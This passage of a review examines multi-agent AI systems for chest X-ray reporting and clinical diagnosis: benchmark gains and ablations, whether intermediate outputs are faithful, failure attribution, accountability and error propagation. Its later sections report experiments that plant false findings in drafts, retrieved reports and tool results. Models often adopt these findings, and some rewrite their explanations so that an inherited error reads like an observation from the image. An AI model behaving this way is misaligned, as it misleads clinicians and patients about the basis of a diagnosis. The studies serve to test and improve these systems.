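Qi and colleagues improved a model without training it. Qwen3-VL-8B, the planner in their EviAgent system, had a Semb score of 26.1 on MIMIC-CXR when it wrote reports alone and 43.6 when it used EviAgent's tools. To calculate Semb, CheXbert turns the generated report and the reference report into lists of 14 disease indicators, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two lists, multiplied here by 100.

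The contrast with the untrained regional agents makes sense because only EviAgent added new sources of evidence. The regional agents were copies of one model, all with access to the same X-ray. EviAgent gained collections of old reports from MIMIC-CXR and a disease classifier trained on data from the same dataset. The classifier produces a list of diseases and Semb compares lists of diseases, so a good classifier supplies almost exactly what the score measures.

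The ablations support this explanation. Without the classifier, the system did worse than Qwen3-VL-8B alone, whereas removing the localisation tools lowered Semb on MIMIC-CXR by only 0.6 points and removing retrieval lowered it by 0.2. The gain was also much smaller on data from other hospitals, where Semb rose from 27.3 to 30.4 on CheXpert Plus (234 test reports) and from 46.5 to 52.2 on IU X-ray.

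Changing the planner made little difference. Qi and colleagues tried four models as the planner on a mix of 500 reporting cases and 500 questions about X-rays, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 grade the output from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1 scored 6.95 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 6.89. When the two models wrote MIMIC-CXR reports without tools, the same grader had rated GPT-5.1 at 4.91 for accuracy and Qwen3-VL-8B at 3.94. The tests differ, but access to the tools seems to have made up for most of the gap between the models.

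How the work is organised can matter a good deal even without new information, at least when a model has many tools to choose from. In one ablation, Qi and colleagues removed EviAgent's initial planning step but kept the same tools, model and images. They measured the effect with RadCliQ, a score that combines word overlap, BERTScore and RadGraph, inverted so that higher is better. Without planning, the score fell from 76.6 to 70.4 on MIMIC-CXR and from 110.2 to 101.7 on IU X-ray. On CheXpert Plus it fell from 48.8 to 44.7, almost the same as Qwen3-VL-8B with no tools (44.6). But a single agent can also plan before it starts writing, and in EviAgent the same model does both.

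### More reviewers

MARCH, the system for chest CT in which fellow agents revise a resident's draft, improved on its resident by a wide margin. Lin and colleagues scored the reports with an F1 for 18 abnormalities, which a labelling model extracts from the text. They then built up the system in steps:

| Version | F1 for abnormalities |
|---|---|
| Resident only | 0.219 |
| One agent, one round | 0.332 |
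| Several agents, one round | 0.352 |
| Several agents, several rounds | 0.362 |
| Complete system | 0.399 |

The largest gain in Lin and colleagues' table, 0.113 of the total 0.180, comes from adding a single reviewing agent, although they attribute the most notable drop to removing the final consensus stage. More agents add 0.020 and more rounds add 0.010. The remaining 0.037 separates the complete system from a version that already has several agents and several rounds, and they do not explain what else changed.

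That first step adds two things at once, a GPT model and retrieved reports on similar scans. Another experiment suggests that the strength of the GPT model isn't the main factor. The complete system scored 0.393 with GPT-4.1-mini, 0.399 with GPT-4.1, 0.392 with GPT-4o and 0.391 with GPT-5. If the gain depended on how well the reviewers reason, GPT-5 should have done better than GPT-4.1-mini. None of these models receives the scan, so they are all limited to what the draft and the retrieved reports contain.

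The retrieved reports are therefore the more likely source of the gain. One of MARCH's search methods matches cases on their predicted abnormalities, the same 18 that the score is based on. Reports found this way would add new information similar to what EviAgent's classifier supplies. To confirm that the reports explain the gain, Lin and colleagues would have to test a fellow agent that revises the draft without them.

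Lin and colleagues also varied the number of fellows from 1 to 20, using only 100 scans because of the cost. The F1 was 0.323 with one fellow, 0.330 with three, 0.335 with five, 0.337 with ten and 0.327 with twenty. They interpret this as an initial benefit followed by a decline as the discussion becomes noisy. With so few scans, the number of fellows could as easily have no effect.

### A text-only test in stroke care

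A lower rate of unsupported statements might matter more to doctors than a higher F1. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this rate for stroke treatment in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*. The models received written case records, including imaging reports but no images, and had to recommend a treatment and classify the cause of the stroke.

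As a baseline, each model answered in free text from a single prompt. The multi-agent version added a summary agent to condense the record, a guide to take the model through four diagnostic steps, and a choice of four fixed answers (clot-dissolving drugs, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical treatment, or not an ischaemic stroke). On average across six models, the share of cases with unsupported content fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. Treatment accuracy rose for every model, including from 68.5% to 83.0% for DeepSeek-R1, the largest open model tested.

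These are substantial improvements, but most of the accuracy gain came from parts that don't require a second agent. In the ablation, the four-step guide added 6.3 percentage points to treatment accuracy on average, the fixed answers added 3.8, and the summary added 0.6. The guide brought in medical knowledge because specialists had written it from clinical guidelines. Anyone could paste both the guide and the list of answers into one prompt. Only the summary involves a handoff, where one agent reads the whole record and another works from its output.

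The summary was more useful for classifying the cause of the stroke, where it raised accuracy by 4.1 points, while the fixed answers lowered it by 5.1. This is some evidence for dividing the work on that task. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the summaries for every model, so the smaller models used the output of a much larger one.

The ablation measured accuracy, so it doesn't identify which component reduced the unsupported content. Yan and colleagues counted a case once if it contained any such content, however much there was. A model that has to follow four steps and pick from four answers may have fewer opportunities to invent something. The reduction would still be useful in an emergency department, but it would then support constraining the output, whether the system uses one agent or several.

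### Unequal computing budgets

Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, kept the model and the information constant. GPT-5.1 diagnosed 302 written cases, with full marks for the right disease and half marks for a closely related one. A single agent scored 48.5%, and a panel of three specialists and a chairman scored 49.8%. A hierarchy scored 50.0%, with a resident listing three diagnoses, a senior resident cutting them to two and an attending physician choosing one.

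The hierarchy's 1.5-point advantage amounts to four or five more correct diagnoses out of 302, and the hierarchy called the model three times instead of once. The single agent also had to name a diagnosis without intermediate reasoning. A fairer baseline would have let it list three candidates before choosing, which requires no second agent.

Almasoud also tested a debate in which a critic had to find evidence against the proposed diagnosis, however strong that diagnosis was, and a judge then decided. The debate scored only 27.3%. The correct disease came up in 44.0% of the debates, but the judge often rejected it. Extra computation therefore does not guarantee a better answer.

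*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy and token use of Meta's Llama-4 and OpenManus, an open-source agent system running on the same model. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. In simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, Llama-4 alone made the right diagnosis in 51.4% of cases and used about 14,600 tokens per case. The standard version of OpenManus was right in 48.1% and used about 93,000 tokens. With a medical prompt and encouragement to use its tools, it reached 60.3% but used about 169,000 tokens, and the improvement over Llama-4 was not statistically significant. OpenManus did significantly better on a set of difficult medical questions, with 30.3% correct compared with 23.2%, but it used roughly 100 times as many tokens and had tools that Llama-4 lacked,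 such as web browsing.

In their tests on cases with images, as in chest X-ray reporting, the agent workflow by itself did worse than the plain model, and adding a specialised tool recovered most or all of the loss. When the image was available from the start, Llama-4 alone diagnosed 25.0% of cases correctly, the standard OpenManus 19.2%, and OpenManus with a medical vision tool 27.5%. When the model had to request the image, the figures were 30.0%, 17.5% and 29.2%. Even with the tool, OpenManus was not significantly better than Llama-4 in either setting, and it used at least eight times as many tokens.

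According to *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), work outside medicine by Wunderlich and colleagues found that, when budgets are equal, debate between agents has a much smaller advantage over self-consistency than over a single answer. If the same is true of medical reports, a good part of the benefit in studies with a one-call baseline comes from the additional attempts. Debate still has some advantage, though, and self-consistency is harder to apply to reports than to single diagnoses, because a program has to break the prose into findings before it can take a majority vote.

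Bokov and colleagues tested eight newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, as panels of medical specialists. For each of 190 difficult written cases, one model played up to five specialists and gave a separate opinion in each role. It then combined these opinions into a report, reviewed it in each role, revised it and wrote a final version. An automated judge, which the researchers had calibrated against physicians' ratings, scored the results from 0 to 3.

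The final report scored higher than the main specialist's clinical opinion for factual grounding (2.39 versus 2.02) and for putting the patient's problems in the right order (2.83 versus 2.31). The score for the quality of the conclusion, which includes agreement with the published diagnosis, rose only from 1.27 to 1.38, and the judge agreed least with physicians on this score. So the process seems to have produced better organised and better supported reports, but there is little evidence that it found the right diagnosis more often.

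The whole process used more than 100,000 tokens per case on average, and Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the computing budgets. They also found no sign that longer discussions improved the reports. Reports that finished after one round of review had a mean score of 2.53, compared with 2.42 after two rounds and 2.44 after three or more. Weaker drafts may have needed more rounds, and some models objected far more often than others, so these scores don't show that further review made the reports worse. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest scores of the eight models, and in about 80% of cases all its specialists accepted the first combined report unchanged.

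## What the intermediate outputs reveal

Even if a pipeline is no more accurate than a single model, the texts its agents exchange might help a doctor understand how it arrived at a report. Designers usually call this benefit interpretability, which covers three properties. An intermediate output is readable if a doctor can understand it. It is traceable if someone can follow it back to its evidence, such as an area of the X-ray or an old report. It is faithful if the final report depends on it in the way it appears to in the log.

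### Readable, traceable and faithful

For the invented patient with an enlarged heart and no effusion, the draft agent's sentence, "There is a small left pleural effusion", is readable but not traceable. Any doctor would understand it, but nothing in it indicates that it came from reports on four other patients.

A text can also be readable without being faithful to how the system reached its conclusion. If the vision agent writes that the woman's costophrenic angles are sharp and the synthesis agent reports an effusion anyway, the caption is clear and true but had no effect on that finding. A doctor who relied on the caption would misunderstand the basis for the diagnosis. CogRad has the opposite problem, because its agents exchange numbers that may well determine the report but that nobody can read.

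An output that is traceable but not faithful is harder to notice. Suppose a system links the words "enlarged heart" to a box around the heart on the X-ray. A doctor can check the boxed area and may find that the heart is enlarged. But the language model may have taken the phrase from an old report and would have written it without the box. The box then helps the doctor verify this finding but doesn't show why the system reported it, or whether it would report the same thing for a patient with a normal heart.

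### Testing whether an output matters

The simplest test of faithfulness is to compare an intermediate output with the final text. If the caption mentions a nodule and the report does not, the synthesis agent has dropped it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the agent used the caption, because the same finding may have come from another source.

A researcher can also remove an output, run the later agents again and see which statements change. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so each version needs several repetitions. This test can miss an output's influence when another output contains the same information. In the invented case, the draft and the key findings both mention the effusion, so the report would probably still include it if only one of them were removed, and testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

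Replacing a detail is usually more informative than removing a whole text, because the synthesis agent still receives the kind of input it normally gets. The researcher changes only one detail, such as "sharp" to "blunted" in the description of the costophrenic angles. If the effusion then appears in the report or disappears from it to match, the report depends on that detail.

### What the regional agents wrote

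Baba and colleagues scored the left and right agents' texts before the integrating agent combined them. The table shows RadGraph F1 calculated only on findings linked to the word "left" or "right".

| Text | MIMIC-CXR: left | MIMIC-CXR: right | IU X-ray: left | IU X-ray: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left agent | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.130 | 0.005 |
| Right agent | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.000 | 0.169 |
| Final report | 0.184 | 0.277 | 0.082 | 0.166 |

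The agents largely kept to their own sides, although the left agent scored 0.066 and 0.082 on findings linked to "right lung". If the final report contains a mistake about the left lung, a reader knows to check the left agent's text first. This makes mistakes easier to trace than in a single model's report, but only to an agent, not to the part of the image behind the statement.

The scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness because they compare each text with the radiologist's report, not with the system's final report. The integrating agent probably has the X-ray too, so it could reach the same finding independently. On IU X-ray, some of what the left agent wrote also seems to have been left out of the final report. For findings linked to "left lung", the agent's text scored 0.155, while the final report scored 0.032.

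Part of that loss may be harmless. In the published example, the left agent wrote that the left lung was "relatively clear" and the right agent that the right lung was clear. The integrating agent merged these into "The lungs are clear." This is a sensible summary, but it drops the words "left" and "right", which the score depends on. It also drops "relatively", which might have made a doctor look again, so that doubt appears only in the intermediate text.

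By trying individual rewards, Baba and colleagues in effect ran a removal test. The unfamiliar input they warn about could make this test understate the missing agent's usual influence if the integrating agent can fill the gap from the X-ray, or overstate it if the gap disrupts the integrating agent's output. Their claim that dividing the work improves interpretability rests on the published example, in which the regional texts are easy to read and the final report agrees with them.

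### A log of evidence

Qi and colleagues designed EviAgent to be traceable. It writes its report from tool results, which they call an evidence chain. In both of their example cases, the report contains statements that the printed evidence does not explain.

In the first case, the system correctly reported fluid and opacities on both sides, an enlarged heart and partial collapse of the lung tissue. It also reported a widened mediastinum, which appears in neither the evidence nor the radiologist's report. The retrieval entry reads only that it "provided supporting clinical context", so a reader cannot tell whether the claim came from another patient's report.

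In the second case, EviAgent wrongly reported pulmonary oedema and an opacity in the left lung. Qi and colleagues trace both errors to the tools and conclude that the planner passed on what it received without inventing anything. But EviAgent's report also mentions an endotracheal tube, which enters through the mouth or nose, while the radiologist described a tracheostomy tube, which enters through the neck. The classifier had recorded only "support devices", so the wrong type of tube must have come from somewhere else.

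The log labels the opacity "Left" and gives it a box that runs from 5% to 38% of the way across the image. Doctors view a chest X-ray as if they were facing the patient, so the left side of the image is normally the patient's right. The box for the heart extends further towards the right side of the image, as it should in the usual orientation. The opacity box therefore seems to lie over the right lung, which would make "left lung opacity" a left–right error. It isn't clear whether the box-drawing tool or the planner supplied the word "Left". A reader can discover the problem only because the log includes the coordinates, which is a good argument for keeping such logs, although the readable label next to them was misleading.

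The ablations provide some evidence of faithfulness. Without the classifier, the Semb score on MIMIC-CXR fell to 23.1, so the reports clearly depend on it. However, Qi and colleagues attribute the size of the fall to the planner, which follows its own early mistakes when it has no list of diseases to guide it. Removing the step that extracts the evidence chain had much less effect, with RadCliQ falling by only 0.8 points on MIMIC-CXR and 3.4 on IU X-ray, presumably because the model could still write from the unfiltered tool outputs.

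These are averages over whole test sets, so they cannot show that a particular sentence depends on the evidence listed for it. Qi and colleagues caution that traceability does not guarantee accuracy, because the tools may supply wrong evidence or miss something.

### From named concepts to a report

In *Towards Interpretable Radiology Report Generation via Concept Bottlenecks using a Multi-Agentic RAG*, Alam, Srivastav and colleagues (2024) tried to make the first stage of the process faithful by design. Their system uses a concept bottleneck to classify a chest X-ray as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal, so the classifier's only information about the image is a list of scores for named clinical concepts.

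GPT-4 proposed 20 descriptors for each class. The system turns the X-ray and each descriptor into embeddings, computes the cosine similarity between the descriptor and each part of the image, and keeps the highest value. It rescales these values to between 0 and 1 and adds them up with a learned weight for each concept:

class score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s* is a concept's value and *w* is its weight for that class. If the concept "patchy opacities" had a value of 0.8 and a weight of 1.5 for pneumonia, it would contribute 1.2 to the pneumonia score. The contributions add up exactly to the score, so they accurately describe how the classifier reached its answer.

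Even so, each value may not measure what its name suggests. The image embeddings come from CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, and the text embeddings come from a separate language model. Alam and colleagues describe no training that aligns the two. A value labelled "patchy opacities" might therefore help separate the three classes without tracking patchy opacities.

The classifier was right 81% of the time on a dataset of 33,920 X-rays, compared with 78% for the best alternatives. Removing the concepts with the largest contributions first sharply reduced accuracy, while correcting three or four concepts in misclassified cases raised it considerably. Both results confirm that the classification depends on the concepts, as the formula requires.

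The guarantee does not extend to the language models. One agent retrieves medical documents on the predicted disease, a "Radiologist" agent uses them to assign each concept an influence score, and a "Medical Writer" composes the report. Alam and colleagues had five language models rate the reports, but did not test whether changing a concept changed the report. The multi-agent version averaged 0.90 for correctness and 0.86 for clinical usefulness, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for a single agent with retrieval. Another AI model had written the reference reports. Alam and colleagues conclude that the ratings confirmed the system's interpretability, but none of the five criteria (semantic similarity, accuracy, correctness, clinical usefulness and consistency) measures it.

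### Finding the agent at fault

Logs should be most useful after a failure. Outside medicine, researchers have studied failure attribution, in which a person or program reads the log of a failed run and tries to identify the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems on general tasks such as finding information on the web.

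They define an error by agent *i* at step *t* as decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success:

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

*Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, *τ* is the original run, and *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the same run with that step corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. In the invented case, that error would probably be the draft agent's unqualified statement that the patient has an effusion.

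Finding the decisive error is slow work even for experts. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. GPT-4o named the right agent in only 53.5% of cases on average when it received the whole log at once, and found the right step in only 14.2% when it went through the log one step at a time.

Two papers from October 2026 report much better results. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) still used GPT-4o but had it reconstruct how information passed from step to step, shortlist up to four errors, and then judge which correction would have prevented the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models. The table shows separate percentages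 of correct answers for a hand-built system, whose logs average 29 steps, and for automatically assembled systems, whose logs average 9.

| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Automatic: agent | Automatic: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model in each column | 82.1 | 39.3 | 66.7 | 52.4 |

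The best programs can now usually identify the agent at fault, but they find the exact step only about 40% of the time in the long logs and 50% in the short ones. The percentages in the bottom row are less certain than they look, because they appear to come from test sets of only 28 and 63 logs. A trained model, *ASCon* (2026), found the faulty step 63.9% of the time on a different test that included code and mathematics.

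Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's internal activations can contain information that is missing from its answer. On the shorter logs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 named the right step at most 14.3% of the time with any of the prompts they tried. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations found the step in 47.6% of the same logs.

#### What a log needs to contain

The low scores are partly due to incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that these missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When cases. They collected 220 failures with complete inputs, prompts and system descriptions. With all of this, a program identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, the figures were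 54% and 17%. Letting the program re-run parts of the failed task raised step accuracy to 33%.

The five-agent X-ray pipeline needs the same kind of record. Someone investigating a falsely reported effusion would need to know whether the synthesis agent received the five old reports, and could not find that out from a log of outputs.

Identifying the agent at fault should be easier in this pipeline than in Who&When in one respect, because there are only five agents and each acts once. But the investigator also has to know what the X-ray shows. Early mistakes, such as retrieving a misleading set of reports, may be the hardest to find. In the hand-built system that Chen and colleagues tested, the program located 52% of faults in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third.

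#### When there is more than one answer

Experts also disagree about which agent or step is at fault. In the first round of annotation for Chen and colleagues, agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently annotated 289 failures differed on the step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The paper argues that several attributions can be valid and that tests with one correct answer make language models look worse than they are. This is a fair criticism of the scores, but it also means that even a perfect log would not always identify a single agent or step at fault.

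Some of the disagreement comes from how the error responsible for a failure is defined. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the error and it didn't, whereas Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake. Both definitions treat a run as either a success or a failure, which suits a question with one answer better than a report with several findings. *DCFA* (2026) allows for failures that no single correction would fix, and defines the decisive error in those cases as the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. For an X-ray report, that could be the error whose correction would remove the greatest number of clinically significant errors from the report.

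### Who is answerable

Finding the faulty agent doesn't determine which person or organisation should be held responsible for the mistake. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, describes a problem of "many hands". Developers, hospitals and clinicians all contribute to the outcome, but none of them fully controls it, so a patient who is harmed may have no clear route to redress. The review draws on legal and ethical analysis and does not measure how often this happens.

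In the invented case, every agent followed its instructions. An investigator could still trace the decisive error to the draft agent, but the more basic fault is that the design doesn't require any agent to check the effusion against the X-ray. The people who chose that design can be identified, so responsibility isn't necessarily spread across more people just because several agents share the task.

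Responsibility is harder to assign when a hospital combines components from several suppliers. One company might provide the image model, another the language model and a third the software that connects them, and a fault might appear only when the components are combined. Xie and colleagues report proposals to allocate duties among developers, hospitals and clinicians in advance, and to keep cryptographically secured logs of what each agent did. They point out that the usefulness of these logs depends on the detail they record. A secured log can prove that nobody altered the vision agent's caption after it was logged, but it cannot prove that the caption influenced the report.

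Without such an allocation, the blame may fall on whoever signed the report. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who worked with AI agents tended to credit the system for successes and blame themselves for failures. A radiologist can reasonably be expected to check a reported effusion against the X-ray, but cannot know that the draft and the key findings both rely on the same four old reports unless the system records where each statement came from.

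## How an error passes from one agent to the next

A chain of agents can be less accurate than any agent in it. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Single Systems* that five radiology agents working in sequence, each 95% accurate, would be right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ = 0.774). They conclude that this raises serious concerns about the safety of multi-agent radiology.

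### What the 77% assumes

The calculation holds if the agents form a single chain, their errors are independent, every error ruins the final result and no agent corrects a mistake it receives. Real systems don't fully meet any of these conditions, and the differences mostly make 77% too pessimistic.

Even in Salehi and colleagues' own lung cancer example, the agents don't form a single chain. One agent reads the CT scan, another reads the PET scan (which shows how active the tissue is), and a staging agent combines their results. The CT agent lists three suspicious lymph nodes, but the PET agent finds little activity in one of them. This disagreement could alert the staging agent to a mistake.

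Agents can also make errors on the same cases. If all five agents failed on the same difficult 5% of patients, the system would still be right 95% of the time. Some errors also do no harm. For example, the fifth report a retrieval agent selects might be a poor match but not change what the draft agent writes.

The assumption about repair matters most here, because designers add refiners and reviewers precisely to remove earlier mistakes.

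### A chain with repair

Let *p* be the share of reports that are already wrong when they reach an agent. The agent repairs a share *r* of these. It also introduces an error into a share *e* of the reports that were right. The share that is wrong afterwards is

*p*′ = (1 − *r*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)

The table shows this calculation for five agents, starting from *p* = 0 and with *e* = 0.05 at every stage. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any system.

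| Share of reports wrong after agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair (*r* = 0) | 5.0% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| Half of inherited errors repaired (*r* = 0.5) | 5.0% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 8.9% |

Without repair, the formula gives the same result as the original sum. If each agent repairs half of the errors it inherits, about 9% of the reports end up wrong instead of 23%. The error rate levels off at *e*/(*e* + *r*), or 9.1%, because each agent then repairs as many reports as it makes wrong, so a longer chain would barely increase it.

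The same formula gives the condition under which another agent is worth adding. The new agent helps only if *p*′ is smaller than *p*, which means that it must repair more reports than it spoils:

*rp* > *e*(1 − *p*), or *r* > *e*(1 − *p*)/*p*

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are wrong, and introduces an error into 5% of the others. It spoils 47.5 correct reports on average, so it reduces the number of wrong reports only if it corrects more than 95% of the 50. If 200 of the 1,000 reports are wrong, it spoils 40 on average and has to correct more than 20% of the 200. The same reviewer could therefore reduce the number of errors in reports from a weak agent but increase it in reports from a more accurate one.

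This model is still crude because it treats a report as simply right or wrong, although a report can contain one false finding among several true ones. It also treats *r* and *e* as fixed, when both will depend on the kind of error and the evidence the agent has. An agent that rewrites freely may correct more errors but also introduce more.

A text-only experiment on patient records gives a clear example of an attempted repair causing a new error. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made the tools that agents use to read and update records fail in controlled ways, for example by returning another patient's data or an out-of-date result. They tested each of nine model configurations on tasks it had solved with working tools. With the faulty tools, the configurations failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of trials.

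In one kind of fault, the tool saved a new entry but reported a timeout. When Qwen3-8B had a policy of simply retrying, it created a duplicate entry in 51 of 60 trials. Without that policy, it created 5 duplicates. The first request had already succeeded, so retrying, which is sensible after a failed request, saved the entry again.

### Planting errors in X-ray systems

Researchers can measure how often a real agent passes on an error by planting one in its input and comparing the agent's output with what it produces from the clean input.

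#### Retrieved reports

*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi et al., 2026) tested the handoff from a retrieval step to a report writer. The writer was LLaVA-1.5, a general multimodal model with 7 billion parameters. It wrote reports on 100 X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR under three conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with three reports on similar cases, and the X-ray with three reports that described conflicting findings.

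Retrieving similar reports doubled the CheXbert F1 from 0.201 to 0.402, while retrieving conflicting ones reduced it to 0.043. With conflicting reports, 98% of the generated reports contained at least one finding that was in the retrieved reports but not in the radiologist's.

Some of that overlap could be chance, because three full reports mention many findings. Idoko and colleagues therefore compared the reports written from the X-ray alone with retrieved reports that the model had never received. They found a matching false finding in 18% of cases, far below 98%. The wording is stronger evidence of copying. Every report in the conflicting condition, but none written from the X-ray alone, repeated at least eight consecutive words from the retrieved text that did not occur in the radiologist's report. The copied passages described one patient's catheter and another's enlarged thyroid.

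Ordinary retrieval also passed on false findings when no error had been planted. With the similar reports, 76% of the generated reports contained a false finding that was also in the retrieved text. Of 28 studies whose reference reports listed no abnormality, 24 had at least one abnormal report among their three matches, much like the invented case of the woman with an enlarged heart, whose matches brought in an effusion she didn't have. False findings shared with the retrieved text appeared in 84% of the cases with the closest matches and 80% of those with the most distant, so the similarity score was little use as a warning.

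Idoko and colleagues attribute the error to the retriever, which seems to match anatomy and imaging conditions better than disease. But the writer also had the X-ray, and the retriever's mistake reached the report only because the writer copied the findings without checking them. A better model than LLaVA-1.5, which missed most of the radiologists' findings in every condition, might do this less often. The collection also held only 400 old reports, which made good matches harder to find.

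#### Drafts

Much newer models also follow false drafts. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 240 chest X-rays. Each model chose one of 12 labels from the image alone, then chose again with additional material. In one condition, this material was a preliminary note rewritten to point to a plausible but wrong finding. The table covers only the cases that a model had answered correctly from the image alone, and averages the results across models.

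| Misleading material | Correct answers that changed | Changed answers that matched the planted finding |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the examination | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Another patient's X-ray | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow at the wrong place on the X-ray | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Misleading text usually led the model to the planted finding, whereas misleading images often changed the answer but seldom to that finding. Lee and colleagues caution that the images may have suggested the wrong finding less clearly than the text did. Still, most pipelines pass text between agents, and text can state a wrong finding explicitly, so the next agent can repeat it.

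The models' accuracy from the image alone was only 8.3% to 35.8%, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which would be easy to change. But general instability explains only a small part of the effect, because an accurate preliminary note changed just 13.3% of the correct answers. In a small trial, GPT-5.5 switched less often when its prompt addressed possible conflicts between the text and the image.

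The model kept about 22% of its correct answers when given the false note, which corresponds very roughly to a repair rate of 0.22. With *e* = 0.05 as in the illustration, an agent with this repair rate would reduce errors overall only if more than about 19% of the reports it received were wrong. The true repair rate is probably lower, because the 0.22 comes from cases in which the model could identify the finding without help.

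#### Irrelevant text and conflicting text

A model may be good at ignoring one kind of bad input and poor at ignoring another. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal. Adding five irrelevant reports, such as those for a knee X-ray or a brain scan, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 0.86 to 0.84. The accuracy of the older LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

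In a separate test, GPT-5 received each X-ray with text about a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, and its accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18. When it received the original text with a different X-ray, its accuracy was 0.82. It also scored 0.83 from the text alone, so the text evidently revealed most of the answers. Since GPT-5 had no warning that the swapped text described another patient, relying on it was not unreasonable. An agent in a pipeline is in much the same position when it receives a draft that is fluent and relevant but false.

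#### Tool results and prose

How an error is presented may also matter. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. After a model had answered from the image, they gave it a false finding, either as structured data from an image-analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

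| Model | Correct at first | Abandoned after tool result | Abandoned after radiologist's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The two conditions differed in more than form. The models saw the tool result only if they called the tool, which Sonnet 5 did in just 8 of its 15 cases. It abandoned 37.5% of its answers in those 8 cases, compared with 20% across all 15. Roy and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the prose from the effect of the radiologist's authority. With so few cases, the exact percentages mean little, but Opus 5 abandoned 1 of its 13 answers in the tool condition and 10 in the draft condition, so a model that resists false tool results may still accept a false draft.

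The explanations made the errors hard to detect. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal domed shape. After the false claim, it wrote that the lungs were overexpanded and the diaphragm had lost its domed shape. Someone who read only the second answer would take it for an observation from the image. In a pipeline, an inherited error could similarly look like independent confirmation.

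None of these experiments altered a caption. Altering one would be the most revealing test of the five-agent pipeline of Yi and colleagues, because the synthesis agent doesn't receive the image and so can't check the caption against it. Most of the models in the X-ray experiments followed false text even though they had the image.

#### A simulated consultation

In one text-only experiment, errors planted in a complete multi-agent system had much smaller effects overall. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) simulated medical consultations with agents for the patient, the doctor, a specialist and the test results, all running on GPT-4.1. A fifth agent inserted a suggestion at a point where the doctor agent's diagnosis had been changing most. Suggesting the wrong area of medicine reduced accuracy from 50% to 48%,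 while suggesting the right area and giving a reason raised it to 60%.

If this test used 50 cases, as the paper's related tests did, a fall from 50% to 48% is a difference of one case. In a subset of 25 cases, a wrong suggestion during the patient interview reduced accuracy from 60% to 32%. That subset contained only cases in which the diagnosis was unstable with both the patient and the specialist, so those cases were probably easier to influence.

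Two things probably made the overall effect smaller than in the X-ray experiments. First, the false suggestion named only an area of medicine, not a specific finding. Second, the doctor agent could keep questioning the patient and ordering tests after the suggestion, which gave it accurate information. It ordered more tests in those runs. An agent that receives one finished draft cannot gather more information this way.

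### One error, two routes

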